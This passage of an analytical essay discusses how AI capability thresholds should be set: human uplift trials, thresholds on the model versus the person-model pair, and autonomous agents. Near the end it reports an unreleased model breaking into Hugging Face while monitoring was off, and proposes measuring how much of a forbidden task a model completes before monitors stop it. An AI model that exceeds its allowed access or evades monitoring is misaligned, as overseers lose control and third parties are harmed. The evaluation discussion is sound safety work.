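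But we can't infer the effect of practice from these comparisons, because nobody assigned people to use the models heavily, and some may have done so because they were stuck. Two in five participants never uploaded an image, although photographs might have helped in work that depends on what things look like. Participants could switch freely between models from three companies and could use them only during sessions. Under Clark and Chalmers's conditions, this falls far short of the constant availability of Otto's notebook. Hong and colleagues studied novices with access to several models, so they didn't test any lasting pair.

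Closer coupling could also have made some results worse. In one task, the models often recommended the wrong materials. People with models submitted their first requests sooner than people without them, but were right about as often. Someone who had learned to accept a model's answers automatically would have gained speed on this task but not accuracy. To separate the effects of practice and trust, researchers could randomly assign some novices to several months of harmless laboratory work with a single model before the trial, and train half of them to check its answers.

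Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. They think benchmarks may exaggerate how much models help untrained novices, while their own trial may underestimate what more proficient ones could do.

With enough practice, the novice may also learn to do the work without the model. OpenAI evidently has this in mind, since its description of the biological danger includes "skill-building". A test that measures people only while they have the model would miss this learning.

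### Three policies

The simplest policy is to name the model in every threshold, because the developer can test the model, alter it or decide not to release it. A proposal that OpenAI made on 30 November 2026 comes close to this policy. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, want industry-wide limits on how far AI can surpass human abilities, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of ten is on average as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones.

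A model's perplexity doesn't depend on who uses it, so it is convenient for a rule but a poor guide to what people can do with the model. It also doesn't capture everything the model can do. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

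The best argument against this policy is that a model could make people much more dangerous before it can do anything dangerous alone. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes this objection to the High threshold for cybersecurity, which requires the model to automate something. Kulveit and colleagues likewise say that looking only at the AI would greatly underestimate the risks. But it doesn't always underestimate them. The models in Hong's trial were chosen for their good scores on biology benchmarks, and they still gave novices at most a modest advantage. A threshold based on the model alone can therefore be reached too late for one danger and too early for another.

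A threshold that names the pair would be closer to the harm, because in most cases of misuse a person using a model causes it. It would also cover a team like the one the revised Anthropic threshold may leave out. But developers don't control their users. A company can't examine millions of possible pairs before release, and the most dangerous users would not volunteer for testing. If a single exceptional person could put a model over the threshold, the developer could not know whether it had complied.

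This objection is weaker when the developer chooses who gets access. The Insider reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber first to selected members of a programme for organisations that do authorised cyber defence. Such a company decides which pairs can exist and could reasonably test a sample of them. It loses that control if somebody steals the model or if it publishes the parameters.

A safety threshold should apply to the model and use results from pairs as evidence. The United States regulates child-resistant bottle caps this way. Testers give the caps to children of a set age and count how many get them open. The rule applies to the cap, but it sets a limit on how many children may open it. OpenAI's clause about novices has almost the same form but gives no number.

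The main difficulty is that evidence from people arrives slowly and is easy to misread. Hong's trial ended in August 2025 and its results came out in February 2026, but two of the companies had released new models before the trial ended. Volunteers doing harmless tasks are not practised attackers, so a developer could present their poor results as proof that a model is safe.

Developers save time by relying on tests of the model alone. OpenAI's governance framework describes routine tests that measure "proxies" for risk, backed by experts' judgement. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic begins its account of the safety evaluations by noting that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. If the threshold is about what people can do with a model, this is reassuring only if a model that is no more capable alone also makes its users no more capable. Differences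 between users could make that assumption false. Anthropic has also used tests with people, such as the "Creative Biology Uplift Trial" listed in the contents of its card for Claude Opus 4.6.

Even so, this third policy seems the best of the three where a person does much of the work, provided that regulators require stronger evidence to clear a model than to put it over the threshold. A large gain among ordinary volunteers should be enough to put a model over the threshold, because practised attackers would probably gain at least as much, but a small gain shouldn't be enough to clear it. OpenAI's governance framework already applies a similar rule to models by treating the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. To clear a model, a developer would need a trial large enough to exclude a gain of a stated size, with users who have had time to practise.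 That would be expensive, so it makes sense to require it only when cheaper tests leave real doubt.

### When the model works alone

The choice between these policies changes when a model works for hours without a person. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the models of 2023, when the company wrote its first policy, as essentially chat interfaces, and notes that models now carry out many steps by themselves. If a model can do a whole job from a one-line request, anyone who can write that line can get the job done, so the user's background hardly matters, and neither does a 2021 baseline. In such cases a threshold for the model alone is simple and closely tied to the harm, and the remaining question about users is who should have access.

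Evaluators need to test the model with its harness and tools, because OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity concerns a "tool-augmented" model. The developer controls its own harness, but a customer might build a better one after release that takes the same model over the threshold.

They also need to define "alone". OpenAI's threshold requires the model to work "without human intervention". OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which announced the first model to reach that threshold, explains this as working "without a person guiding each step". A model that a person corrected once an hour would meet the second description but not the first. Evaluators could avoid this ambiguity by reporting how often the model succeeds with no help, with one correction, and with as many corrections as the person likes.

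People won't be able to delegate every task to a model equally fully. An attack on a computer system can take place entirely in software, whereas laboratory work still needs hands and equipment. OpenAI calls physical access to laboratories and materials a barrier, though not an absolute one, in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*. So a framework can reasonably have a biology clause about novices and a cyberattack clause about the model, as OpenAI's does.

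People also matter when a model works alone, because somebody has to be able to stop it. The first limit in OpenAI's November proposal would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor the model, which is a capability of their staff and monitoring tools. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20 per cent more computing power and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It had not been running on the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because OpenAI had underestimated what that model could do. For an overnight job, evaluators should therefore test the model together with the people monitoring it. They could have the model attempt something forbidden in a sealed environment and measure how much it gets done before anyone stops it.
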